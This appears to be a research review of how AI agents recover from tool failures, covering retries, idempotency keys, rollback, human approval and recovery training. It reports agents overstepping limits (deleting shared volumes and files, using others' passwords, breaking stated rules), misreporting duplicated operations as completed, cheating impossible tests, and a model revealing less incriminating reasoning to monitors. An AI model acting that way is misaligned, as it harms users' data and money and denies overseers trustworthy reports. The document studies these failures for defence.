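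Lee and colleagues' experiment with three openly available models suggests that questioning an agent can reduce violations somewhat. The violation rate was about 48% when the user said nothing or only told the agent to continue. It was 41.7% when the user asked whether the agent was confident in what it had just done, and why. The question contained no facts about the task, so any agent that it stopped either had the necessary information already or could find it. When the user instead wrote that they trusted the agent, the rate was 65.3%. Most of the gap between the question and the expression of trust therefore came from trust raising violations.

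### Which explanation fits which case?

Several explanations can be true of the same action. If an agent recognised a limit, something else must have made it cross that limit, and either training or repeated failure could have done so. An agent can also recognise one limit and misjudge something else. For example, the PocketOS agent may have recognised that nobody had given it the token and still been wrong about what the volume contained. The only two explanations that exclude each other are that the agent mistook a particular refusal for a fault and that it recognised the same refusal as a limit.

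When an error is vague, such as one from a read-only file, the evidence suggests that agents misread the refusal as a fault. A clear rule stops many of them from taking drastic action. When agents delete the wrong database or folder, the most likely immediate cause is that they misidentified the target, although the evidence comes from incident reports and often depends on the agent's own account.

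When an agent breaks a rule it clearly received, a learned tendency to finish the task is a better explanation than confusion. Shen's experiment shows that training can create such a tendency in a small model. It is uncertain whether this explains the behaviour of the largest commercial models, because their developers haven't published a comparison of the same model with and without that training.

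The best evidence that repeated failure drives agents to drastic actions comes from cases where an agent cheats on an impossible test. There is little evidence yet that it drives destructive actions, and it can't explain cases like PocketOS, where the public account mentions only one problem before the deletion.

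## When should an agent stop, ask or undo its work?

Developers can limit the damage from a bad recovery action without knowing what caused it. They can cap an agent's retries, stop calls to a failing tool, make the agent check before it acts, save copies of its work or require a person's approval. No policy prevents every kind of harm, so the choice depends largely on what the next action could change and whether anyone could undo it.

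### How many retries are enough?

A retry limit makes the agent stop repeating a call after a set number of failures. The limit is usually combined with *exponential backoff*, in which the agent waits longer before each new attempt, for example one second, then two, then four. Randomly varying the waits keeps many agents from retrying at once and overloading a server that is just recovering.

A circuit breaker automatically blocks a tool that keeps failing. The AWS guide *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* gives an example in which the host blocks a tool when more than half of its calls fail within 60 seconds or five calls in a row time out, then tests it again after 30 seconds. While the tool is blocked, the agent can use another tool, offer a reduced service or hand the job to a person.

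Both policies count failures regardless of their cause. Three retries may be too few for a server that takes a minute to restart, while any retry is useless for an account without permission, so AWS recommends separate limits for each tool. A cut-off can also lead an agent to do something more harmful. If the host blocks the broken upload tool and offers no permitted alternative, the agent may try the administrator's password next.

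In their main test, Suresh Babu and Agrawal compared their supervising program, which diagnoses each failure, with simpler programs at six levels of fault, for 1,800 runs each. The calls in the table include tool calls, planning by the model and checks on the results.

| Response to a failure | Tasks completed | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 1.61 |
| Always retry | 94.5% | 2.24 |
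| Always replan | 93.8% | 3.63 |
| Match the action to the cause | 98.8% | 3.25 |

Matching the recovery action to the cause of the failure worked better than replanning and took fewer calls. Compared with retrying, it raised the success rate by 4.3 points but took about 45% more calls. One of those calls checked the final result. The check made no difference when faults were visible, but when faults were silent, the program completed 82.4% of tasks without it and all of them with it.

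The advantage of diagnosis shrank as the number of recovery attempts allowed grew. With five attempts per task, retrying alone completed 99.2% of tasks and matching completed 100%. These tools also mostly looked things up or did calculations, so a needless retry couldn't duplicate anything, whereas retrying a payment could charge someone twice.

### Why doesn't a timeout show that a payment failed?

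Suppose an agent tries to pay a supplier £400 and the request times out. As with the timed-out upload, either the request or only its confirmation may have been lost. The request may also still be in a queue and go through two minutes later. The agent can check the list of payments, which will show the payment if it was completed but won't show it if the request was lost or is still queued. If the payment isn't listed and the agent pays again, the supplier will be paid once if the first request was lost, but twice if it was queued.

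An agent can safely repeat an operation that is *idempotent*, which means that repeating it has no further effect. Setting a support ticket's status to "closed" is idempotent, but adding a comment to the ticket isn't. A service can make payments safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, a label that lets the server recognise a repeated request.

According to Liu and colleagues, a retry is justified only if a valid key protects the call or there is proof that the original attempt ended without effect and can't take effect later. An empty list of payments isn't proof. The key must be the one the agent sent with its first attempt, and it works only until the service discards it, which in their test was after 24 hours.

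*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often agents break this rule across nine models, six simulated services and 25,930 runs. When an operation had gone through and only the confirmation was missing, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. When the request was still in progress, the same check found nothing, and the operation happened twice in 56% of runs.

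Li proves that checking alone can't solve this. Suppose an agent's policy always finishes the job within ten minutes if the original request has failed. The agent must then resend the request within those ten minutes, having seen no sign of the original. If the original is only an hour late, the agent sees the same thing for ten minutes, so it resends the request and the operation happens twice.

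Waiting works if the delay has a short, known limit. When late requests always took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking gave the right result in 99% of runs. When the delay could be anything from 40 seconds to two hours, even an hour's wait gave the right result in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes. When a program attached a key to every operation, agents succeeded in 94% of runs and took a minute and a half, but this is only possible with services that accept keys.

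Some client programs retry a timed-out call before the model sees any error. Li also found that this cut success from 72% to 50%. Agents duplicated 13% of the operations they had no way of checking, compared with about 30% of those they could check. When they couldn't check, they usually asked the simulated operator instead of trusting an out-of-date list.

An agent may have several steps with uncertain outcomes at once and have to choose between checking, waiting, retrying, reversing and handing over. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, had a planning program recommend the next step to two language models. The models reached a confirmed safe finish in 30 of 58 tasks with the advice and 9 without it. However, the planner needed a complete list of the ways each service might behave. In a separate test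 without language models, simpler methods finished as many tasks as the planner did (28 of 37).

### Check, ask or act?

Checking before acting means looking at the target's actual state before changing it. To see when this is worthwhile, suppose an agent is stuck on a job worth 100 points and could finish it by deleting a storage volume and recreating it. There is a 5% chance that another system shares the volume, in which case deleting it loses 10,000 points and the job fails. Asking a person loses 10 points because of the delay, but the person always knows a safe way to finish. Checking what else uses the volume loses 1 point.

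| Choice | Volume not shared (95%) | Volume shared (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 100 | −10,000 | −405 |
| Ask first | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Check, and stop if shared | 99 | −1 | 94 |
| Check, and ask if shared | 99 | 89 | 98.5 |

Deleting at once is the worst choice even though it works 19 times out of 20. If *p* is the chance of sharing, deleting at once beats asking only when 100(1 − *p*) − 10,000*p* > 90, or *p* is below about 0.1%, and it beats checking only when *p* is below 0.01%.

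An agent could do this sum correctly and still get the wrong answer, because it has to estimate *p* itself. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed its deletion would affect only the test system. An agent that confident would put *p* close to zero and delete. A fixed rule that the host checks every volume before deletion doesn't depend on the agent's confidence, though each check counts as 1 in the sum.

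The check also has to be very reliable. If it misses one shared volume in 20, the value of checking and stopping falls from 94 to 69, which is less than the value of asking. A check can miss a system that the agent's account can't see, or one that starts using the volume a minute later. The comparison applies only if the agent is allowed to delete the volume.

### Going back to a saved state

Rollback means saving a copy before a risky step and restoring it if the work goes wrong. According to *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), an exact restoration is possible only if there is a complete record of the earlier state, the agent can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it.

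Undoing an agent's changes can also destroy work that someone else has done since. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring an agent's saved copy of a file erased edits that another person had made after the agent's. Merging the two versions kept both sets of edits if they were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits unresolved. In another test, removing a table that the agent had created also removed a row that somebody had since added. The database then matched its original state, so a comparison with that state would not have revealed the loss.

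Rollback works better where nobody else is involved. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, the agent can request a rollback, but a reviewer, the same language model with different instructions, decides whether to go back. The model then picks the point to return to and writes notes on what went wrong. The researchers tested this on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and research questions that required web searches. The table gives average success across the three.

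| Model | No recovery method | Restart with notes | Earlier rollback method | Rollback with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 39.2% | 43.9% | 41.0% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.9% | 58.1% | 47.7% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.9% | 73.5% | 70.0% | 76.5% |

The earlier rollback method made two of the three models worse, so being able to roll back isn't enough. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded on 67.9% of the science tasks with no recovery method, 69.4% with rollback alone, 70.5% with notes alone and 76.8% with both. An agent that rolls back without notes can repeat its mistake, and one that only keeps notes still has to work with the results of that mistake. The full method rolled back about once per task and needed nearly ten extra model calls.

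### Reversing a half-finished booking

Agents also change things in other people's systems, where they have no saved copy to restore. They can sometimes counteract such a change with a *compensating action*, such as cancelling a flight they booked. Database researchers introduced the idea in the 1980s for long transactions.

Suppose an agent has to book a flight, a hotel and a hire car. It books the flight and the hotel, but the car booking fails, and the traveller can't reach the hotel without a car. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, built a program that would deal with this as follows:

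1. It records every tool call and result as the agent works, including the confirmation numbers for the flight and hotel.
2. When the car booking fails, it retries if the error looks temporary, and then looks for another way to book a car.
3. If that fails too, it cancels the hotel and then the flight, using the recorded confirmation numbers.
4. It adds an account of all this to the agent's conversation, so that the agent doesn't go on to charge the traveller a booking fee.

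The program undoes the steps in reverse order because later steps can depend on earlier ones. For example, the hotel might have given a discount to the airline's passengers.

The traveller may still be worse off than before. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky tool calls, explains that in classical planning an action is reversible if some sequence of actions restores the state before it. Booking a flight that costs £40 to cancel doesn't meet this definition. Li makes the same point about payments: "a refunded double charge was still charged." Other actions can't be reversed at all. Nobody can make a recipient unread an email, take a password back from everyone who has seen it, or recover a deleted file that had no copy.

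Perera and colleagues' program handles such actions badly because it assumes that a tool has no side effects if it can't find a compensating action for it. It could therefore cancel the hotel and flight but do nothing about an email telling a client that the traveller will arrive on Tuesday. Compensation is even harder when other agents are involved, since one of them may already have added a second passenger to the booking.

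On a set of airline customer-service tasks, the program raised success from 82% to 97%, while tokens per task rose from 48,000 to 77,000. In a harder test, similar to the trip above, the agent had to book flights for three people, then cancel the first two bookings after the third failed, which it always did. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, an ordinary agent failed all three runs, and the program succeeded in two. With GPT-5.4, both failed every run. Three runs are too few to show why the newer model did worse.

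Perera and colleagues have a separate program undo the agent's actions, partly because the agent may be confused. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked and destroyed the files by moving them to a folder that didn't exist. When the user asked for the files back, the agent looked for them in that folder. Vanlightly doubts that an agent in this state should attempt repairs, and recommends logs and read-only backups that don't depend on the agent.

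### Stopping with an accurate report

If the agent has no permitted options left, or has used up its retry budget, it should stop and report what it finished, what it reversed and what it doesn't know. After failing to book the trip, it might write: "I couldn't book a car. I cancelled the hotel at no charge. My request to cancel the flight timed out, so please check with the airline before you book another." If a rule stopped the agent, the report should also quote the exact message it received, in case the block was a mistake.

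This policy fails when the report is wrong. In 90% of the runs where Li's agents had duplicated an operation, they reported the task as completed. The report form had a field for operations with uncertain outcomes, but in 80% of those runs the agents listed none. The host can partly compensate by attaching its own list of calls that timed out.

An agent can also stop too easily. An agent that stopped after every timeout would never pay a supplier twice, but it would leave some suppliers unpaid. Liu and colleagues therefore score duplicates and unfinished work separately.

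### Are people a reliable fallback?

Asking a person helps only if the person makes a better decision than the agent would have. In August 2026, Yan tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 were overreach, such as reading private messages, buying a $25 lounge pass and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

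One group approved or refused every action. A second group approved or refused only the actions that a language model had flagged, which included all seven cases of overreach. A third group first wrote "allow", "ask" or "never" rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Judged every action | Judged flagged actions | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
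| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent deciding | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Even the most protective arrangement let through about two in five cases of overreach. The people who wrote rules did worst, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then usually approved the action when asked. Every attempt to read private data was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked nothing legitimate, but only 10 of the 35 chose it. The rule writers felt as much in control as the other groups. After Yan corrects for multiple comparisons, the difference between writing rules and judging every action remains statistically significant, but the difference between writing rules and judging flagged actions could be due to chance.

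Some of these approvals were reasonable, since a person can agree to something they hadn't thought of requesting. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. Excluding that request, the approval rates were about 32%, 40% and 61%. But the rule-writers also approved 24 of the 56 requests to overreach in ways they had earlier said the assistant never should. No real money or messages were at stake, which may have made everyone less careful.

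Approval rates like these would change the decision about the storage volume. Asking was worth 90 on the assumption that the person never approves deleting a shared volume. If people approved 40% of such deletions, asking would be worth about −112. People would presumably be more careful with a live database than with a lounge pass, but only if they could tell from the request that a live database was at stake.

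Many approval requests show the user a command but not what it will do to their files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script could contain anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 31 of them the user had approved the action based on an uninformative prompt of this kind.

### Can caution depend on what is reversible?

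Critics of these policies argue that a cautious agent isn't much use. If it stops or asks at every step, the user might as well do the job themselves, and many users respond by approving everything. In 80 of the 290 reports of damaged files, the user had turned on automatic approval, which can spare them hundreds of prompts in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that someone who keeps clicking "approve" may be tired or in a hurry rather than growing more confident in the agent.

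The usual advice is that an agent needs to be cautious only about actions that are hard to reverse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends letting routine, reversible actions run, giving the user perhaps 30 seconds to cancel some others, and waiting for approval before anything irreversible or expensive. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly distinguished deleting something they could easily restore from making a permanent change to a system.

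In the storage volume example, suppose the host saves a copy before anything is deleted. Deleting a shared volume then causes an hour's disruption, a loss of 50 instead of 10,000. Deleting at once is now worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 50 = 92.5, slightly more than asking. A reliable backup can therefore both limit the damage and remove a reason to interrupt somebody.

Waghmare and Sufi's results suggest that taking reversibility into account may do little to reduce interruptions in practice. They sorted 536 tools into five classes by how far anyone could undo their effects, and applied the classes to recordings of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at work. Over 1,209 ordinary runs, a simple rule of asking before every change would have interrupted the user 1,895 times, and their system 1,904 times. Their system would also have stopped the harmful action in all 29 of the attacks they could trace,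 compared with 18 for the simple rule, but only because it treated website visits as possible data leaks. Saving copies of files before the agent added to them would have removed only one interruption from the ordinary runs.

People also disagree about what is reversible. Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with help from an AI system, agreeing with the original class for 75 and rating 67 as harder to undo. Whether a change can be undone often depends on who might have seen it, which a tool's description doesn't reveal.

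## Can models be trained to recover well?

A host can limit the harm from a bad recovery action, but it would be better if the agent chose a good one. Developers can try to improve the agent's choices in three ways. They can train the model, which changes its *weights*, the stored numbers that determine its output. Without changing the weights, they can also show the agent lessons from earlier failures while it works, or write instructions into the prompt. All three methods have raised recovery rates in experiments, though mostly with small models and on tasks where carrying on was the right choice.

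### Learning from corrected mistakes

The simplest kind of training uses a model's own mistakes. In *ToolReflection*, Polyakov, Alimova and colleagues (2025) gave a model requests that needed a tool and collected the calls that failed. They turned each one into an example containing the wrong call, the tool's error message and the right call. Then they *fine-tuned* the model, training it further to reproduce these examples.

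The test used 89 requests that each needed one of five real services, with three attempts allowed per request. In the harder version, the tool descriptions contained no examples of correct use. A model trained on a wide range of tools, but not on corrections, succeeded on 40.4% of requests both at the first attempt and after three, so it gained nothing from the error messages. After training on corrections, the model succeeded on 44.9% at the first attempt and 62.9% after three. When the descriptions did include examples, both models scored 72.9%. The training helped when the error messages supplied information missing from the tool descriptions.

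Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, extended this approach to longer tasks and to faults in the tools themselves. They built the training data as follows:

1. They took a record of an agent doing a task and inserted a failure, such as a timeout or a malformed result.
2. They cut the record off at the failure.
3. They had GPT-5 write a new continuation that included a suitable recovery.
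4. They fine-tuned models on more than 50,000 of these records, with extra weight on the recovery steps.

PALADIN also helps while the agent runs, by matching each error to the closest of about 55 known failures and applying the recovery action listed for it. The table shows the share of failures that agents recovered from. ToolReflect is PALADIN's name for ToolReflection, and CRITIC has a second model check each call. Vuddanti and colleagues built their own versions of both.

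| Model | Untrained | ToolReflect | CRITIC | PALADIN without the list | PALADIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8% | 56.3% | 63.4% | 48.6% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 23.8% | 65.9% | 76.3% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 37.7% | 73.7% | 81.7% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 87.2% | 89.9% | 81.2% | 96.1% |

Training alone raised recovery by 27 to 38 percentage points over the untrained models, but it did not beat ToolReflect on any of the four models. PALADIN's lead came from the list, which added another 15 to 31 points. GPT-5 wrote the recoveries, simulated the tools and graded the answers, so the scores may partly measure how closely an agent's recoveries resemble GPT-5's.

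Vuddanti and colleagues also tested errors that were not on the list and report recovery rates above 79%. But these rates are the same as those in their main results, so it is unclear how well the agents handled new errors.

### Rewarding successful recoveries

Fine-tuning trains a model to copy existing recoveries, while reinforcement learning rewards the model's own successful attempts. *Bench2Robust* used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on simulated customer service for a shop, where 40% of ordinary tool calls went wrong at random. In some tasks, the original tool would work if the agent kept trying. In others, a tool was blocked throughout and the agent had to switch. There were also tasks where every route was blocked and the agent was supposed to hand the task over.

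The researchers kept 402 of the 1,339 tasks for testing. They also wrote recovery notes for the agent to read while it worked. The notes listed alternative tools, rules for retrying and stopping, and estimates of how often agents had recovered from each kind of error.

| | Success without failures | Success with failures |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.3% | 20.1% |
| Trained | 64.5% | 26.4% |
| Untrained, with notes | 65.3% | 36.9% |
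| Trained, with notes | 63.9% | 40.8% |

The notes helped the untrained model more than twice as much as training did. The comparison favours the notes somewhat, because the program updated the notes' estimates after each test task using its actual outcome, which a deployed agent may never learn. In a separate test that included the training tasks, fixed notes still raised success by 14.6 points.

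Little of what the model learned carried over to other kinds of work. Without notes, training on shop tasks raised success under failures by 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 points on a general test of tool calls, but produced no clear gain on telecoms tasks. Each result comes from a single training run.

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) based the practice failures in *Agent-Reflex* on real ones. They logged 177,700 tool results, found 24,510 errors among them, and inserted errors of the same eight types into 557 simulated services. Nine models attempted the tasks. Another model compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and wrote short lessons about what had gone wrong.

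The researchers turned a lesson into training data by resetting a failed attempt to the moment before its first mistake, showing the lesson to the model they were training, and letting it continue. If the model finished the task, they kept the new attempt as an example but deleted the lesson, so that the model would learn to recover without being told how. They made more examples by restarting tasks from the beginning and by having a simulated user correct the agent. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, where some of the attempts included tool failures.

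This training raised Qwen3-8B's average score on five tool-use benchmarks from 40.2 to 58.6. The best competing method scored 53.6. On a separate benchmark with faulty tools and difficult users, the score rose from 12.3 to 29.1, compared with 25.9 for an earlier method that also trained on disrupted tasks.

Some of that gain came from the model getting better at the tasks in general. On customer-service tasks, the share of its fault-free score that the model kept when tools were faulty rose only slightly with training, from 54% to 62%. On the benchmark's other tasks, the share rose from 29% to 54%, which is better evidence that the model had learned to cope with faults.

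Other methods train the model to write a diagnosis before it tries again. *ReGRPO* (2026) takes a successful call, inserts a mistake such as a wrong argument, and runs the altered call to get a real failure. The reward depends on whether the corrected call works, minus a penalty for the diagnosis. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) trains the model on a similar sequence and tests it on separate examples. In both, the model practises on errors that a better call can fix.

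### What should the reward pay for?

Suppose an agent in training can't upload a report because it doesn't have access to the folder. It could stop and say so, or it could use an administrator's password, which would work 60% of the time. If the training program gives one point for a completed upload and nothing otherwise, using the password earns 0.6 points on average and stopping earns zero. Even a workaround with a 1% chance of success would score better than stopping, so training would favour it.

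Now suppose an honest report of failure earns 0.2, and the program catches half of all breaches and deducts a penalty *c* for each one it catches. Using the password earns 0.6 − 0.5*c* on average. The honest report earns more only if 0.6 − 0.5*c* < 0.2, so the penalty must exceed 0.8. If the program caught only one breach in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 4.

These calculations assume that the agent keeps its point for the upload even when the program catches the breach. If it loses that point as well, using the password earns 0.3 − 0.5*c*, and any penalty above 0.2 is enough. Cancelling the reward for an improperly obtained result therefore removes much of the need for a large penalty.

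The average detection rate can also obscure which breaches the program misses. If the program detects every borrowed password but never detects a change to the folder's permissions, it may still catch half of all breaches. But changing the permissions would earn the full 0.6 no matter how large the penalty was, so the agent would learn to change them instead of borrowing a password.

An agent that can earn 0.2 for honest failure may give up before it has tried the permitted routes. For this reason, *Bench2Robust* gave no reward for correct stopping. An agent earned up to one point for finishing and up to 0.3 for partial progress, with nothing if it made the same call four or more times. It therefore couldn't earn the full reward on tasks with no route left, and the researchers don't claim that their agents learned when to stop. A developer who knows which practice tasks are impossible could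 reward honest failure only in those. Since the agent couldn't tell in advance which tasks were impossible, it would have a reason to look for a permitted route first.

### Training against destructive actions

OpenAI found that its Codex coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company added a simulated user who made conflicting edits during training tasks, and used reinforcement learning to reward the model for leaving those edits in place. OpenAI also changed the instructions in its command-line tool so that the agent would ask about conflicting edits before continuing.

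To measure the effect, OpenAI built a test of whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers this under accidental data-destructive actions. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 for avoiding destructive actions, the later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.86, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.90. GPT-5.5 improved far more at undoing its own work without touching the user's, managing a perfect reversal about half the time (0.52), up from 0.18 for an earlier model.

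A good score on this test doesn't rule out other kinds of deletion. A model can preserve every edit it recognizes as a user's and still be wrong about which folder it is deleting, as GPT-5.6 was.

OpenAI reports broader progress in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). In browsing and office work, GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to lose data, make unauthorised transactions or get round controls. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitoring flagged it for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often. OpenAI attributes the improvement to changes throughout training, from the original data to the scoring in reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed.

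The halved rate of flags may also overstate the improvement. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, so a monitor that reads this reasoning could miss more of what Astra does. OpenAI also cautions that seeing no failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

Anthropic tests for the same problem. The contents list of its Claude Mythos Preview system card names two evaluations of destructive or reckless actions, one with a synthetic system behind the tools and one based on resampling from Claude Code. In the later Claude Mythos 5 card, Anthropic reports that the model still sometimes takes such actions to achieve a user's goals. Analysis of its internal activity indicated that the model was aware of crossing a line.

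### Lessons while the agent is running

An agent can also learn without any change to its weights if a program saves lessons and shows them to it later. The timing of those lessons matters. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied an existing method that keeps a growing set of advice in front of the agent throughout each task. Removing the advice about failures raised the agent's average score on a simulated shopping site from 0.335 to 0.391. In one case, rules about recovering from bad searches led an agent to keep comparing products after it had found the right one, and it never bought anything.

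Sentry shows the agent a lesson only when the lesson is likely to apply. It checks the agent's last five steps for signs of trouble, such as repeated actions or claims that the results don't support. When it detects a problem, it gives the agent a diagnosis and up to five lessons from similar failures. It then checks whether the agent recovers over the next ten steps, and saves a new lesson only if the agent does. If the agent issues an invalid action, Sentry only prompts it for a valid one.

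With Qwen3.5-9B, Sentry raised the average shopping score from 0.170 to 0.468, while the best competing program reached 0.264. It also raised the share of software problems solved from 20% to 30%. To isolate the effect of the lessons and diagnoses, the researchers copied the agent's state at 200 points where Sentry was about to provide them, then let one copy continue with this help and the other without it. The agent recovered from the immediate problem in 60.5% of cases with help and 33.5% without.

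Getting past the immediate problem often made no difference to the final result. The copy that received help had a better final score in 74 of the 200 pairs, a worse one in 25, and the same one in 101. Sentry also judged the recoveries itself, though human reviewers agreed with 82% of the judgements they checked.

*ReflexGrad* (Kadu and Krishnan, 2026; first published in November 2025) helps an agent recover within a single task. A language model scores each step from 0 to 10 for progress. Every third step, the program makes a small revision to the agent's written strategy. If five scores in a row fall below 4, the program treats the strategy itself as wrong, diagnoses the cause and writes a short new plan. It then leaves the plan unchanged for five steps so that the agent has time to carry it out.

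They tested this on 134 simulated household tasks, such as finding an object, heating it and putting it away.

| | Qwen-3-8B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery method | 35.1% | 46.3% |
| Diagnosis only | 42.5% | 53.0% |
| Small revisions only | 61.2% | 69.4% |
| Both | 75.4% | 88.1% |

The combination added more than the two parts did separately, probably because small revisions can't fix a strategy that is wrong from the start. The method still did poorly when an agent couldn't work out which appliance it needed. Mistakes are also easy to recover from in a simulated kitchen, where a wrong attempt usually wastes only a few steps.

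### Instructions in the prompt

Prompting takes the least effort, and it can help a lot when the host has already identified what went wrong. *When the Database Fails* (Alijanpour Shalmani, Rezvani Boroujeni and Yuan, 2026) tested six open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as booking assistants. Each model received a customer's first message and a database lookup result that was correct, empty, about the wrong kind of service, or an error.

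The researchers compared three prompts. The first gave no advice about failures, the second told the model not to invent anything and to admit failures, and the third gave a step-by-step procedure for handling each status the database could return. Compared with no advice, the procedure cut invented answers by 50% on one set of conversations (MultiWOZ) and 42% on another (SGD). The second prompt cut them by about a third on both.

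The paper gives the average rates as 30.5% falling to 15.3% for MultiWOZ, and 20.9% falling to 12.2% for SGD. It describes them as rates on failed lookups, but they match its breakdown by failure only if they also include the correct lookups, where no model invented anything. On failed lookups alone, the rates were about a third higher:

| Lookup result | MultiWOZ, no advice | MultiWOZ, procedure | SGD, no advice | SGD, procedure |
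|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong kind of service | 47.8% | 20.8% | 31.0% | 17.0% |
| Error | 39.7% | 14.2% | 29.0% | 14.0% |
| Empty | 34.3% | 26.3% | 23.0% | 18.0% |

The procedure helped least with empty results, and it worked much better for some models than others. The paper reports that models still invented answers at rates of 6 to 37%, which would be roughly 7 to 49% of failed lookups. Phi-3 had the highest rate. On SGD, it invented more answers with the procedure than with no advice, so developers can't assume that an instruction that helps one model will help another.

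These failures also came with a status that the procedure could refer to. Silent failures, such as partial data, don't.

### Does persistence lead to overreach?

None of these experiments measured both legitimate recovery and overreach after a tool failure. The studies that trained agents to recover didn't count unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's scores for destructive actions don't show how well its models recover from ordinary errors. It is therefore unknown whether training an agent to persist makes it more likely to exceed its authority, or whether training it to hold back makes it give up on faults it could have fixed.

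The practice tasks may teach agents to keep trying when they should stop. Dong and colleagues kept a task with an inserted failure only if the agent could still recover, so these tasks contain no examples of a failure after which it should stop. In *Bench2Robust*, random authentication errors cleared after at most two failures in a row on the same tool, unless that tool was blocked for the whole task. Reinforcement learning raised success on tasks with these errors by 10.2 points when the agent also had the recovery notes. An agent could learn that a rejected login is worth trying again, even when somebody has withdrawn its access.

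Under PALADIN's list, an agent that is refused access with a 403 error should stop and report that it lacks permission, whereas an agent that gets a missing-page error may try another tool. Vuddanti and colleagues don't report how often their agents followed the 403 rule, so we can't tell whether the agents still made this distinction after training that mostly encouraged recovery.

Lessons saved at run time could spread overreach from one task to the next. Ji and colleagues' program saves a lesson if the agent has stopped failing and is making progress again, without checking whether the agent was authorised to do what it did. If an agent used someone else's password to open a locked folder, the program could save that as a successful recovery.

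There is a little evidence on whether training a model to show restraint makes it do less work. Shen's penalty for breaking a stated limit didn't reduce how much work the model did, but the tasks never required it to tell a fault from a deliberate refusal. A model that learned to stop at every "permission denied" message would score well on tests of restraint, but it would also stop when someone had made a file read-only by accident.

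Researchers could measure both effects by adding a fourth kind of task to the three in *Bench2Robust*. In these tasks, another tool would work but the rules forbid using it. Researchers could train two copies of a model, one with these tasks and one without, and reward honestly reporting failure when no permitted route was left. They could then test both copies on unfamiliar tools, counting how many faults each one recovered from and how many refusals it got around.

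## How can recovery behaviour be tested?

To judge how well an agent recovers, a tester has to know what went wrong in each run and what the agent should have done about it. Testers can rarely determine both from records of everyday work, so researchers usually cause the failures themselves, which is called *fault injection*.

### What a test has to record

Suppose a tester wants to know how an agent responds when it isn't allowed to write to `board-papers`. A sound test needs:

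- A known failure. The server returns the 403 message every time, so luck can't decide whether a retry works.
- A known correct response, which the tester fixes before the run. Here, the agent should report that its account lacks access.
- A record of every action. If the agent gives itself access, uploads the report and then restores the old permissions, only the log will reveal the change.
- A check of the final state. The agent's own report isn't enough, since an agent can claim an upload that never happened.

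*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) defines a *corrupt success* as a run that reaches the right final state by breaking the required procedure. About 27% of GPT-5's successes were corrupt, and for a Mistral model the share was 76% on retail tasks and 78% on airline tasks. The definition also includes runs in which the agent didn't fully answer the user's question, so many corrupt successes may have done no harm.

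### Five measures and two invented agents

Suppose we test two agents on 100 failures. In 60 of them, the agent can still finish the task in a permitted way, while in the other 40 a rule or missing permission prevents this.

| Measure | What it counts | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recovery | The agent finishes the task by a permitted route | 56 | 50 |
| Honest failure | No permitted route is left, and the agent stops and says so accurately | 6 | 37 |
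| Fabrication | The agent reports as fact a result it didn't obtain | 6 | 3 |
| Action beyond the mandate | The agent does something nobody authorised | 30 | 1 |
| Unnecessary stopping | The agent gives up although a permitted route is left | 2 | 9 |

Each run counts once here, though in a real test an agent could exceed its mandate and then lie about it.

If every unauthorised action finished the task, A completed 86 tasks and B completed 51. A tester who counted only completions would choose A, even though 30 of its completions came from unauthorised actions, such as logging in with somebody else's password. A responded correctly to 62 failures and B to 87. A made six more correct recoveries than B but took 29 more unauthorised actions. A tester who gave no credit for honest failure should therefore still prefer B if one unauthorised action does more than about a fifth as much harm as one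 correct recovery does good.

Counting how often an agent stops would be no better, because an agent that stopped after every failure would never exceed its mandate but would abandon all 60 tasks it could have finished.

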